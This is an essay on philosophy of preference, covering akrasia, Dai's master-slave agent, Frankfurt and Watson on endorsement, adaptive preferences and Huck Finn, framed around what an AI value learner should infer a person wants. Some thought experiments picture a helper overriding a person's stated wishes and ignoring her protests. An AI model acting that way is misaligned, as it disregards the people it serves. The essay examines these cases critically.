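The student's case is harder because several of her states can meet the realist's definition at once. Her plan ranks studying first, and a cue-triggered urge pulls her towards the phone. Both are real and combine with her beliefs to affect what she does. For example, the urge leads her to the kitchen if she believes the phone is there. Even if Hausman and Muehlhauser agreed about everything happening in her brain, they could still disagree about what she prefers. Hausman would count everything that moves her,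 which puts the phone first at nine o'clock, while Muehlhauser would count the plan.

A realist might try to settle this by looking for the states on which the others depend. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), considers one candidate, a person's innate reward function. It gives positive values to things like food, sex and some social interactions, and negative values to injury and illness, while people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. Butlin calls it a person's "most fundamental values", in the sense that she learns her other values from it and they depend on her circumstances. He sees some promise in it as a guide for machines, because a life with a high reward might include knowledge and achievement as well as food. Psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and achieve goals for their own sake.

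But he also gives reasons for pessimism. On one reading of the theory, the reward is a signal inside the brain, so electrodes in a person's head could give her a highly rewarding life. The relationship between reward and pleasure is uncertain. People may have several reward functions if their learning systems use different ones, or none if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice.

Butlin judges whether the reward function is a good target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person, using philosophers' lists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. That standard doesn't come from the brain, so someone could accept his description of how people learn to value things but reject the standard, and insist that the student's degree matters more than any of the rewards from which she learned to care about it.

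The realist can stop looking for a single preference and say that the student has several, which conflict. This may well be the most accurate description of her, but a helper that can either lock the phone or leave it alone still has to act on one of them. Often it won't face this choice, because her inner processes agree. Kulveit expects the parts of a mind to agree easily that it is better not to die a horrible death, and a helper doesn't need a theory of preference to keep the student from being run over. It does need one when her inner processes conflict, as they do at nine o'clock, when she had planned to read her book but feels an urge to use her phone.

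## When conscious and unconscious aims conflict, whose preferences are they?

The best reason to side with a person's conscious aims is that she can pursue them across situations and revise them when she learns something, not simply that she is conscious of them. Even that reason isn't always decisive. Philosophers use "weakness of will", or akrasia, for acting against one's own better judgement, as the student seems to do at nine o'clock. The term assumes that the judgement is hers and that the scrolling is a failure to live up to it. Someone who trusts her choices could reply that she did what she wanted and was mistaken in what she said about it.

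### A weak will or a good excuse

In a 2007 post on the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that much, and perhaps most, talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias rather than real inner conflict. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks, and who sincerely prefers alcohol to his family. Admitting this would horrify people, but calling himself a fool gets him some pity, and he can go on drinking either way. By the same reasoning, the student says she wishes she had studied because that is what people expect students to say.

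Caplan also proposed a test using stickK, a company that some academics at Yale were about to launch. Its users sign contracts with themselves and lose money if they miss a target, such as a certain weight. Caplan predicted that few people would sign up, because most people who say they want to change don't want to. On Econlib (2014), he reported that stickK's website claimed about $17 million at stake and 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. He thought this was impressive for a start-up but a failure by national standards. He questioned how much a smoker really cares about quitting if she won't take a weekly cheek swab to keep herself honest. In another post on Econlib (2014), he claimed support from psychologists, who have measured how far people's words differ from their actions.

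Low demand for contracts is weak evidence, though. One of Caplan's readers at Econlib pointed out that a contract only adds an incentive, and that someone who truly wants to change already has one that isn't working. Suppose a dieter stakes $500 on a contract that raises her chance of success from 30% to 50%. She would still lose the money half the time, so she would pay $250 on average for a 20-percentage-point increase in her chance of success. Signing makes sense only if losing the weight is worth more than $1,250 to her. If it is worth $1,000, it makes sense for her to refuse, even though she wants to lose weight quite a lot.

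People might have other reasons to refuse such a contract. The economist Robin Hanson suggested, according to a reader of his blog Overcoming Bias, that people might want to lose weight but want even more to avoid doing something new and socially unusual. The reader added that people might also dislike giving up their freedom to a contract with strict monitoring. Some people do pay for self-control in other ways. Members of Weight Watchers step on a scale in front of each other. One of Caplan's readers agreed to give his mother $20 for every workout he skipped, and he skipped two or three in four or five months.

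A more basic difficulty is that whatever keeps the student from opening her book might also keep her from signing a contract. Caplan's test for this is whether a person would act differently at gunpoint. He reasons that someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder would stop washing her hands if threatened with a gun, so she is able to stop, and if she doesn't, she must prefer washing. But a person with a broken foot would also climb the stairs at gunpoint, and that wouldn't show that her foot is fine. The test shows that a person can act under enough pressure, but not whether the difficulty she faces on an ordinary day is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it.

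### Are the two theories equivalent?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2009), in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, called Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory and the usual view the Naive Theory. He had once found the Cynic's Theory plausible but came to think that the two describe the same facts. When he procrastinates by browsing the web, he is consciously convinced that he would rather study, and he has no conscious plan to trick anyone into believing it. He has even tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. If this is deception, he has deceived himself first, which makes him more convincing to other people.

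On the Naive Theory, the drunk really wants to stop and an unconscious force takes over his actions, while on the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to continue and his conscious mind takes over his thoughts. On both theories, his conscious mind produces his words and his unconscious mind produces his behaviour. Alexander concludes that the theories differ only in which mind's preferences a theorist calls real. An economist has good professional reasons to choose the preferences revealed in purchases, and a philosopher who studies thought may choose the conscious ones.

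This equivalence holds only if the drunk believes what he says. Caplan's drunk "won't admit" his preference, which suggests he knows about it. In a later Econlib post about people who stay unhealthy, Caplan wrote that they say, "and perhaps even believe", things that are untrue. A liar and a self-deceiver should behave differently in private, because a liar has no reason to try to change when nobody will know about it.

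People do try to restrain themselves in secret. Before an exam, one of Alexander's readers changed his Facebook password to a random one and arranged for it to be mailed to him later. When a friend phoned to invite him out and teased him that he would only waste the evening on Facebook, he did not mention that he had locked himself out. Someone who only wanted to look studious would have had no reason to do this, and would have had good reason to tell his friend if he did.

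But the secret password is also a problem for Alexander's theory. If the unconscious mind determines what people do, and the conscious mind only what they say, it is hard to explain how the password came to be random, since a conscious plan seems to have produced that action. The description that the two theories share is therefore incomplete, because conscious aims sometimes determine what people do.

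A cynic could borrow an answer from *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander, 2010). In its model, the unconscious mind wants things like sex and status. Because these sound bad, it keeps a conscious mind that sincerely believes in compassion and honour and does the talking. People soon notice when someone's actions never match her words, and in time she would notice too, so the unconscious mind allows some good behaviour, but no more than it needs to. A man in love with an environmentalist gives to the World Wildlife Fund if the donation is small and she is likely to be impressed. He may also give when she isn't there, to keep himself convinced that he cares. Alexander once crossed the street to avoid a beggar, and he explains that this let him keep his money without having to see himself refuse.

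On this model, a secret attempt at self-control could be a way to feel like someone who tries. If so, it should take little effort. A student who only wants that feeling will put her phone in a drawer she can reach from her chair, whereas one who wants to study will give it to her flatmate until the exam. The difference doesn't always reveal the motive, because a student who wants to study might keep her phone nearby in case of an emergency. One of Alexander's readers inferred from the model that people should procrastinate less when they can impress others only by reaching a goal and not by working towards it, but he couldn't tell from his own life whether this was true. Alexander replied that many people volunteer to help an organisation and few of them finish the projects it gives them. Others thought that he had crossed the street for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding an awkward moment.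 He never claimed that the model explains all weakness of will.

Both theories may be true of the same person at different times. Another reader of Alexander's earlier post sometimes decides that there is no need to study as long as people expect it to happen, and at other times truly decides to study and then doesn't, and says the two feel quite different. A false plea of weakness can even hide a better preference. For example, a concentration camp guard who wants to kill as few people as possible might tell his superiors that he knows his duty but is easily distracted. Some apparent conflicts are not real. Alexander describes a rich environmentalist who wants higher taxes for conservation but won't give up her SUV. A reader objected that she can consistently want the tax and keep the car, because one car makes no noticeable difference and a tax on everyone does.

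So the theories differ about the drunk who lies, and evidence can sometimes show that he is lying. They are much closer to equivalent for the student if she believes what she says, tries to act on it in private, and scrolls anyway. A cynic and a naive observer could then agree on everything she thinks and does and still disagree about what she really wants.

### An agent with two sets of aims

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes an imaginary agent designed to make this disagreement precise. Anyone who proposes a method for extracting a person's preferences can apply it to the agent and see whether the result seems right. The agent has an unconscious part, which Dai calls the master, and a conscious part, which he calls the slave. The unconscious part has fixed aims, which are health, sex, status and power. It cannot move the agent's body and can only give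 the conscious part pleasure and pain, and rewrite the conscious part's aims. The conscious part decides what the agent does. It wants to feel pleasure, avoid pain, and achieve whatever other aims the unconscious part has given it.

Normally the conscious part doesn't know that the unconscious part is shaping its aims to gain status. Suppose the agent could win status as a mathematician. The unconscious part makes the conscious part obsessed with number theory, and if anyone asks, the agent honestly answers that it loves mathematics for its own sake. Later, politics offers more status, and the agent suddenly becomes convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it ought to go into politics and philanthropy instead.

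Dai's model leaves out weakness of will, but it reproduces other human behavior. The agent can sincerely say that it seeks power only to help others, then lose interest in helping them once its power is secure. It wants pleasure, yet it would refuse a wire in its brain that gave it nothing else. An agent with such a wire would have little chance of gaining status or power, so its unconscious part has made it averse to the wire.

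Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences a method should extract.

| Whose preferences | What a helper does while the agent loves number theory | What it does after the revelation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole agent's | Gets it health, sex, status and power by the easiest route | The same | It overrides everything the agent says it cares about |
| The conscious part's | Helps it prove theorems | Helps it run for office | The result depends on the date |
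| A compromise | Helps it prove theorems that will make its name | Helps it do good in ways that people notice | Somebody has to set the terms |

The argument for the first answer is that the conscious part looks like a subroutine. Any mind contains many processes that pursue subgoals, and an observer who saw only one of them would mistake its subgoal for an ultimate aim. Nobody counts those subgoals among the mind's true preferences, so it is unclear why number theory should count. But a helper that accepts this argument might get the agent a famous prize for work the agent hadn't done. The agent would be appalled, and the helper would ignore its protests as it would any other subroutine's.

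Several of Dai's readers thought that the master was really natural selection, which has no moral claim on anyone. One wrote that people are slaves with dead masters, because their pleasures and pains once served a purpose but now, outside the environment in which people evolved, drive their behavior without any plan. Dai replied that he meant the unconscious parts of a living mind, which respond to new circumstances. If that reader is right about real people, though, they have no coherent unconscious aims for a helper to serve, and the first answer works only for the toy model.

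Dai offers two arguments for the second answer. First, perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, which would exclude the unconscious part. Second, the conscious part runs the agent's life from day to day and could rebel. For example, while still altruistic, it could build an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part had time to delete the altruism. This second argument assumes that the conscious part controls action. In Alexander's version of the model, the unconscious part moves the body and the conscious part only explains the movements, so the conscious part couldn't rebel.

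The problem with the second answer is that the conscious part's aims don't last. A machine that extracted them before the revelation would fill the agent's future with number theory, and one that extracted them a week later would fill it with politics, so whoever chose the date would also choose the outcome. Dai thinks this randomness seems wrong. A reader asked why it should matter, since people fall in love partly by chance and on reflection want the person they love no less for that. This is a good reply to someone who thinks an aim must have a respectable origin, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry. A person who fell in love by chance usually loves the same person a week later, whereas the agent would be stuck with a future it had stopped wanting.

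A helper that reads the conscious part's aims only once ties the agent to an arbitrary moment. It could avoid this by asking the agent again every morning, but it would then pursue whatever aims the unconscious part had most recently written into the conscious part. The helper would indirectly serve the unconscious part as another means of gaining status.

One reader imagined a machine that froze a small boy's aims, so that he would always value sweets and video games and think girls were icky. Most people would say that the boy's aims ought to change. Another reader was glad to be no longer obsessed with video games, but said the change had been a disaster for the child of fifteen years earlier, "tantamount to death". That reader would protect a conscious part that didn't want its aims rewritten, even if that part didn't know it was in danger.

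Dai attributed the third answer, a compromise, to Hanson and said he didn't understand the reasons for it. Hanson explained that the unconscious part adjusts the conscious part's aims slowly and imprecisely, and that the conscious part suffers because it can't anticipate the changes. Both would do better if the conscious part's aims were closer to those of the unconscious part, since they would need less adjustment. For example, the agent might settle for being a mathematician who admits to enjoying applause. The drawback is that hypocrisy is useful. An agent whose conscious aims are purely noble attracts allies it might not attract if it honestly reported a wish for status.

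Hanson showed why two parts of a mind that have to live together should get along. Dai asked whether the conscious part would still owe the unconscious part anything if it could take over completely, by building a powerful AI or by modifying itself. Hanson answered that neither part of a human mind can function without the other, and that he had no reliable opinion about minds so different from ours. His argument therefore doesn't support compromise in the case Dai asked about. A helper powerful enough to give one part everything it wants would need a reason other than convenience to give the other part anything.

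### The case for counting only conscious preferences

If unconscious aims do not matter in themselves, no compromise is necessary. Alexander argued in 2009 that they don't, because conscious minds can be rational, are informed by morality and have qualia, and he defended this view in a long exchange with Hanson. He can reason that there are no ghosts, but he still wants to run from a haunted mansion. He supposes that his unconscious mind is sensibly trying to avoid danger but can't tell that running makes no sense here. His unconscious mind also leads him to value one photogenic American above a starving Ethiopian, which he wouldn't respect in anybody else's morality. Because he has obsessive-compulsive disorder, he sometimes feels that he must close a door 82 times, and his other unconscious urges seem to him more like that one than like anything worth respecting.

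He argues from qualia that he has no more reason to pity an unconscious desire than to pity a rock. Although he feels his lust, it has no feelings of its own, so only he could suffer if he refuses to satisfy it. This seems right about processes that nobody feels. The argument gives less support to the student's plan to study, since what she feels over an evening could favour using her phone instead.

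Another argument for the same conclusion assumes that only welfare matters. Someone's welfare in a situation is how strongly she prefers it by her own measure, and she can measure this only for preferences she can become aware of. The argument then uses the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. A preference is strong to the extent that it tends to seize attention when it is at stake, as the preference to stay alive does when someone is in danger. A thermostat cannot attend to anything, so its preferences have no strength and do not count.

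This argument doesn't require the student to be thinking about a preference at the time. Her wish to stay alive counts while she is asleep, and her unnoticed fear of being bad at her subject would count if she could come to notice it. But if attention measures the strength of a preference, a buzzing phone may count for more than an exam three weeks away, though nobody would normally judge how much a phone matters to her by how easily it gets her attention. The argument also has an odd consequence for a machine that could work on every problem at once without having to focus. Its preferences would count for nothing because it lacked a human limitation. A defender of the argument replied that nobody finds it strange for an ability to begin as a remedy for a weakness, and that flightless animals, for example, may have evolved wings because they could not run fast.

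By 2011 Alexander had a different argument, which doesn't depend on feeling. He held that the unconscious mind mostly has tendencies, not preferences. Tornadoes destroy towns, but it would be pointless to offer them a few empty villages in exchange for sparing the rest, because they don't want to destroy towns and can't keep a deal. Similarly, a dieter can't bargain with her craving by eating one biscuit today in return for having no craving tomorrow. It may still be wise to give in a little to prevent a larger lapse, as foresters let small fires burn to prevent large ones, but not out of fairness to the craving.

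He tests for a preference by asking whether it persists when the situation changes. When he is on a diet and there is a cookie in front of him, he feels an urge to eat it. If the cookie were replaced by a red button that would move one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would gladly press a green button that removed the urge. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, and he would refuse to press a button that took the wish away, because then he would never go into space.

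The red button is the better half of this test. The green one tests whether the person would choose to be rid of an urge. She would make that choice consciously, so this half partly assumes that her conscious mind has the authority to decide. The red button tests only whether the urge steers her towards the same result by a new route. The student's habit of reaching for her phone might well fail the red-button test. If someone offered to read her friends' posts aloud at nine o'clock, her hand might still go to the phone. Her interest in her friends would probably pass, since she would look for news of them in some other way if her phone broke.

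Alexander's later view counts against Dai's first answer, because the toy agent's unconscious part has stable aims by design and Alexander doubts that ours does. But he thought the conscious mind did only a little better. It understands what a preference is and sometimes acts on one, but many people sincerely believe that helping others is the most important thing in life and yet give away much less than half their income. If an aim must be stable across situations to count as a preference, then some conscious aims aren't preferences either.

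### The case against

Hanson's main objection was that Alexander had heard only his conscious mind's side. Alexander's evidence that his conscious mind is more rational and more moral consisted of that mind's own opinions. He isn't aware of any experiences in the rest of his mind, but that doesn't show there are none. And examples of unconscious folly don't show that conscious thought does better, because a comparison needs evidence about both. Alexander answered that the same complaint could be made against any judgement, such as his belief that he is more likely than a creationist to be right about evolution. He also said that his unconscious mind no more disagreed with him than his kidneys did, and that Hanson had given no evidence of a second rational person in Alexander's head.

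Alexander is right that he can't step outside his own judgement, and that Hanson would have to say more to show that there is a second person. But the unconscious mind can have better aims without being a person. The man who locked himself out of Facebook accepted his friend's invitation, enjoyed the evening, and did very well in the exam three days later. If he had stayed in as planned, he would have missed the evening and gained nothing. He thought that cases like this were much rarer than afternoons when he wasted his time and felt worse for it, and he suggested asking which choice leaves a person feeling better. Hanson also held that sometimes the conscious goals are best and sometimes the unconscious ones are. However, this is a claim about what is good for someone, and a helper could accept it and still deny that the person preferred the better aim.

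A deeper objection is that conscious aims are made largely from unconscious judgements. One of Alexander's readers asked where the values he consciously pursues came from, since unconscious processes make some things seem pleasant and others boring. In moral thinking, for example, someone may adopt the principle that more total happiness is always better. A philosopher then points out that, on this principle, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one. The person recoils and revises the principle. Her conscious theory has given way to a reaction she did not reason her way to, and most people would say she had learned something about her values.

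A conscious aim may also be a mistaken plan for getting something else. Suppose a man feels generally unsafe, and his brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. He consciously believes that the world should contain as much cheesecake as possible, and can give elaborate reasons. A machine that served only his conscious aims would fill the world with cheesecake and leave him feeling as unsafe as before. The student's degree could be like this if she wants it because she expects it to finally make her parents proud of her. A learner would have to know that before it could tell whether passing would do her any good.

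None of this requires the unconscious process to have preferences of its own. The man's fear explains why his plan will disappoint him, and he could recognise this if someone showed him. So the objection is strong against a learner that only records a person's conscious aims, but it doesn't show that the man's fear should be weighed alongside his aims.

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, extend the argument about unconscious aims from the mind to the body. A body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, repairs wounds and fights cancers, mostly without the person's knowledge. It has thousands of goals in the sense that a thermostat has one. People can't report these goals, so a machine would have to learn them from biology. The examples are clearest when the conscious mind seems to be wrong. A girl with anorexia says that she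 is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her heart is slowing from lack of food. A student who has failed his courses and lost his girlfriend wants to die, while every organ but his brain works to keep him alive.

Few people would want a machine to obey either of them. But the examples don't show that livers and hearts have preferences that matter for their own sake. The girl may have other conscious aims, such as seeing her friends next year, and may be grateful once she recovers. In other cases the body seems to have no claim. Someone in severe pain with a terminal illness may want to die while her heart goes on beating, and most of those who speak of the body's values accept that a doctor should respect her instructions. To tell these cases apart, they have to rely on something other than what the body is trying to do. A helper needs to know how bodies work, but it can use that knowledge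 to predict what will happen to a person without treating her body's aims as her preferences.

### Who gets to choose

A reader of Dai's post argued that we are the conscious part and we are designing the machine, so whatever we choose to extract will be our preferences. On this view, we can still give the unconscious part as much weight as we like. Another reader agreed that we don't need an objectively right method, because people can take whatever preferences they want.

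Someone deciding about her own life can hardly avoid relying on her conscious self. When the student considers whether her love of gossip deserves more of her evenings, she does so consciously, and no other part of her mind can do it for her. Alexander made a similar point in 2011 when he admitted, half in jest, that what he was typing was allied with the conscious faction of his mind. But this shows only that her conscious self will make the decision. She could still decide badly, and her decision would still depend on the aims she happened to have that day.

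It doesn't help anyone who looks at the student from outside, because neither a machine nor the people who build it are her conscious part. If they choose to serve her conscious aims because they identify with their own, their choice expresses their preferences, not hers. The second reader saw this. He said that if he met an alien built like Dai's agent, he would serve whichever part had the preferences he found more appealing, even if that meant destroying the other. He expected that this would usually be the conscious part, and that it would have some sympathy for its master. But a helper that chooses this way is no longer trying to find out what the other person wants.

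A third reader asked what would happen if a helper told the conscious part about the unconscious one and then asked it what to do. Dai said he didn't know, and that this was one of his own questions. This is probably the best approach for an outside helper, because it uses the conscious part's ability to take in new information and doesn't rely on an aim formed in ignorance. The agent might give up number theory in disgust after learning why it loves the subject, or it might love it anyway, as people go on loving someone they met by accident. But it would answer according to its aims at the time, and the unconscious part could rewrite those the next morning.

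## Is what a person endorses what she really wants?

Endorsement separates the wants a person accepts from those she merely notices, but she can reject something she deeply cares about, and she can accept something only because she has never had a better choice. If a helper told the student about her unconscious motives and then asked what it should do, her answer would be an endorsement. Endorsement is a narrower test than consciousness, since she is fully conscious of the pull of her phone but wishes it would go away.

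### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gave the best-known account of the difference. He calls a desire to do something, or not to do it, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. He calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her "will". At nine o'clock the student's will is to scroll, although she also wants to study.

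People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, so that he can understand them better. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might make sure beforehand that he can't. The student, by contrast, wants her wish to study to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition.

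Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but fails. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan carefully how to get the drug, and may even feel some desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. All three take the drug, so an observer who only counted doses would infer the same preference in each. A doctor who cured all three would give the unwilling addict what he wants and take away something the willing addict wants to keep. The wanton endorses neither desire, so the doctor would have no endorsed preference to follow in his case.

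In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) rejects the economists' utility function as a definition of what a machine should learn, partly because of the unwilling addict. In that theory, a preference is only a rule that maps the state of a person and her surroundings to a choice, so it cannot represent a desire that she wishes she didn't have. Sotala also describes a test in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A machine that inferred their preferences from their pointing would conclude that they want fewer treats.

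Frankfurt, writing about free will, grants that both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally his own. He says only that the addict makes one of them "more truly his own" by siding with it. A person may side with a desire on a whim, and she can deceive herself about her second-order desires as well as her first-order ones. So when the student tells a helper that she wants to want to study, the helper has only her report of an endorsement, which she may have given because she would be ashamed to say anything else.

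### Why a second desire should settle the matter

Suppose the student wants to act on her desire to study, but also wants to be the kind of friend who answers messages at once. These second-order desires conflict. A third-order desire could favor one of them, but her third-order desires might conflict too.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so bringing it into a conflict adds another contender without giving any of them authority. A person could also be a wanton about her second-order desires, and not care which of them wins.

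Frankfurt had seen that the series could go on forever. He answered that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with one of her desires. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has decided that there are no further questions to ask about that desire. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to ask a further question doesn't answer it. And if decisive commitment is what matters, the student can commit herself directly to studying, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary.

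Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing good in the injury, not even a small benefit outweighed by the costs. More often, people value what they desire but desire it more than they think it deserves. The student thinks keeping up with her friends is worthwhile, just not tonight.

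On this account, people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. The student wants her wish to study to prevail because she judges that passing her exam matters more than tonight's posts. Watson doesn't always side with judgement against appetite. People value a good meal partly because they get hungry, and someone who never felt hunger could hardly understand why others value dinner. The student may likewise value gossip because she enjoys it, and a helper that cut all of it out of her life would be ignoring one of her values.

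Watson takes a person's values to be roughly the principles and ends that she would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as belonging to a good life. He admits that few people have a complete list. He also notices that a desire can temporarily change a person's judgement, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only as long as the desire lasts. At nine o'clock the student may sincerely judge that a friend's news can't wait. A helper that follows Watson should therefore ask her in the afternoon, but it then has to assume that the afternoon is when she judges best.

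Someone could also ask why her judgements have more authority than her desires. Watson replies that she can reject any of her values only by relying on others, and that if she rejected them all at once she would have no point of view left. This is a good reason to think that she must hold some values, but it doesn't show that any particular judgement expresses what she wants. She might believe that medicine is the most worthwhile career and happily choose film studies, with no sense of having given in to temptation. Watson later conceded something like this in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), allowing that people can wholly embrace a course of action that they don't think best.

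Frankfurt developed his own answer in two later essays. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared deciding to stop reflecting with deciding to stop checking a sum, which isn't arbitrary if one has checked it and is confident that another check would give the same result. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he argued that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she understands her own state of mind and has no wish to change it. Satisfaction doesn't require a further desire, so the series of desires about desires ends. The comparison with arithmetic is of limited help, though, because a sum has a right answer that someone else can check, and a person's confidence about her own wants may only mean that nothing has yet disturbed it.

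### Endorsing what one has had to accept

People can also become satisfied by giving up. In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences. Someone with an adaptive preference has stopped wanting a thing because she couldn't have it, without noticing the change. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can get.

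Imagine a woman whose parents took her out of school at eight to look after her brothers. At thirty she says she has no wish to learn to read. She feels no conflict about this and wouldn't like to have that wish. She seems to pass Frankfurt's test, and she also passes Watson's if she calmly judges that reading is no part of a good life for her.

Neither test depends on where her preference came from. In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and says that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He may be right about responsibility, but a helper that used the same test would protect a craving that someone else had planted.

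Watson does discuss desires that come from upbringing. A man raised to think divorce is wicked may still shrink from it after he stops seeing any reason to stay married. Watson doesn't count this aversion among his values, even if the man expresses it in moral language. But Watson can exclude it only because the man's own judgement opposes it. The woman who doesn't want to read agrees with her upbringing, so Watson can't exclude her aversion on the same grounds.

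In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum discussed poor women in India, some of whom had come to accept lower pay than men as the way things were. A government that gave people only what they asked for would give such women less because they had learned to expect less.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell adaptive preferences from others. Elster argued that if a person is free to do something else and still wants what she has, necessity can't have shaped her want. So a helper could offer the woman a place in an evening class and see whether she takes it. But the offer doesn't undo twenty years of exclusion, and she may refuse because she is afraid of looking stupid. The test also can't rule out adaptation in someone who loves the only village she could ever have lived in, although she might have chosen it over any other.

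In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the process that formed her preference if she had attended to it, with nothing interfering with her ability to reflect. The woman might well be angry if she thought about why her brothers stayed at school and she didn't. But she might also think that girls ought to look after their brothers, because her upbringing gave her both the preference and the standard by which she judges that upbringing.

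Nussbaum relied less on history, since many adaptations are harmless or even good. Children who want to fly like birds soon stop wanting to, and are probably happier for it. She identified the harmful cases using a list of things that everyone should have the opportunity to do or be, such as being healthy and having an education. The list explains why a helper should worry about reading but not about flying. But it is a view about what is good for people, so someone who uses it to overrule the woman has stopped trying to find out what she wants.

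Serene Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, combined the two approaches. On her account, a suspect preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. A helper can partly check the last criterion by improving the woman's situation and asking her again what she wants.

If she comes to love reading after a month of lessons, that doesn't prove she secretly wanted to read all along, since the lessons may have created the want. For the same reason, none of these tests can uncover a real preference beneath the one she reports. They can show that her contentment is weak evidence against offering her lessons, which she could still refuse.

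### Rejecting what one cares about

Upbringing can also teach a person to reject one of her better desires. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a white boy from the slaveholding American South who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that Jim is another person's property and that he ought to turn Jim in. But when he meets men looking for runaways, he leads them to think that the man on his raft is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

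Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call this inverse akrasia, because Huck does the right thing against his own judgement. If the real Huck is the one who reflects and judges, then protecting Jim was a lapse, like the student's scrolling, and a helper that served his considered judgement would have given him the nerve to hand Jim over. Yet most readers admire Huck for protecting Jim. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that theories which identify a person with her reflective reason, or with her higher-order volitions, can't explain why.

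They propose that praise and blame depend on the whole self, so that an action reflects well or badly on someone to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and don't conflict with other deep ones. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, other philosophers hold the related view that an action expresses who someone is if it comes from what she truly cares about, whether or not she endorses caring about it or is even aware of it. On such a view, the student's interest in her friends could be as much a part of her as her ambition, if it also shapes where she chooses to live and what she would give up for them.

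A defender of endorsement can answer that Arpaly and Schroeder are explaining praise, not preference. Scanlon separates the question of what makes a desire a person's own from the question of what makes her responsible for acting on it, which are easy to confuse in Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict. Huck could deserve credit for his loyalty to Jim even if, all things considered, he would have preferred to be a boy who turned him in. This reply is fair but limited, because Scanlon also points out that a desire may be someone's own because of its role in her life and its relation to her other desires, rather than because she freely adopted it. Huck's loyalty could be his own in that way.

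The defender can also deny that Huck rejects his loyalty. Frankfurt says that a second-order volition need not be a moral judgement. Later in the novel Huck decides to help Jim even though he expects to go to hell for it, and by then he may well want his friendship to decide what he does. If so, the case is a problem for Watson, who goes by what a person judges good, but hardly for Frankfurt. Watson could try to treat Huck's conscience as a leftover from his upbringing, like the man's horror of divorce. But the man no longer sees any reason for his horror, whereas Huck never works out what is wrong with his society's view of slavery.

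Some scholars doubt that the novel supports the argument. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, thinks that a careful reading, especially of the last part of the book, doesn't support the lesson Arpaly draws from it. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* denies that Huck is weak-willed, even in reverse. It attributes his failure to report Jim to a moral incapacity, meaning that his sense of who he is leaves him without the motivation to do it. This diagnosis is different, but it also places something important about Huck outside his judgement.

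Suppose we change the story so that a boy like Huck sincerely wishes he could stop caring about Jim, and would take a pill to do it. His endorsement is now clear, and a helper that hands him the pill destroys what many people would call the best thing about him. This case shows that a person can care deeply about something and reject it. It is less clear that it shows which of the two he really wants, because our reaction may depend on which side we agree with. Consider a man who believes in racial equality, sometimes feels pulled towards discrimination, and wishes he didn't. His conflict has the same structure as the boy's, but few people would say that his urge is the real him.

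### What observers call the true self

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, tested reactions to almost exactly this pair. They gave each of 54 undergraduates one of two stories. In one, a man believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to a pull towards discrimination. In the other, which earlier researchers had based loosely on Huck, a man believes in favouring his own race but sometimes gives in to a pull towards equality. Both men wish the pull would stop.

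The students rated several statements from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The claim that the man "actually values" what he is pulled towards, despite his conscious beliefs, averaged 4.41 when the pull was towards equality and 6.63 when it was towards discrimination. The claim that his true self drew him that way averaged 4.07 and 5.63. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings when asked whether his feelings drew him that way, and whether his beliefs did. So both groups saw the same conflict in the man, but they were more inclined to attribute the pull to his true self when it was towards equality.

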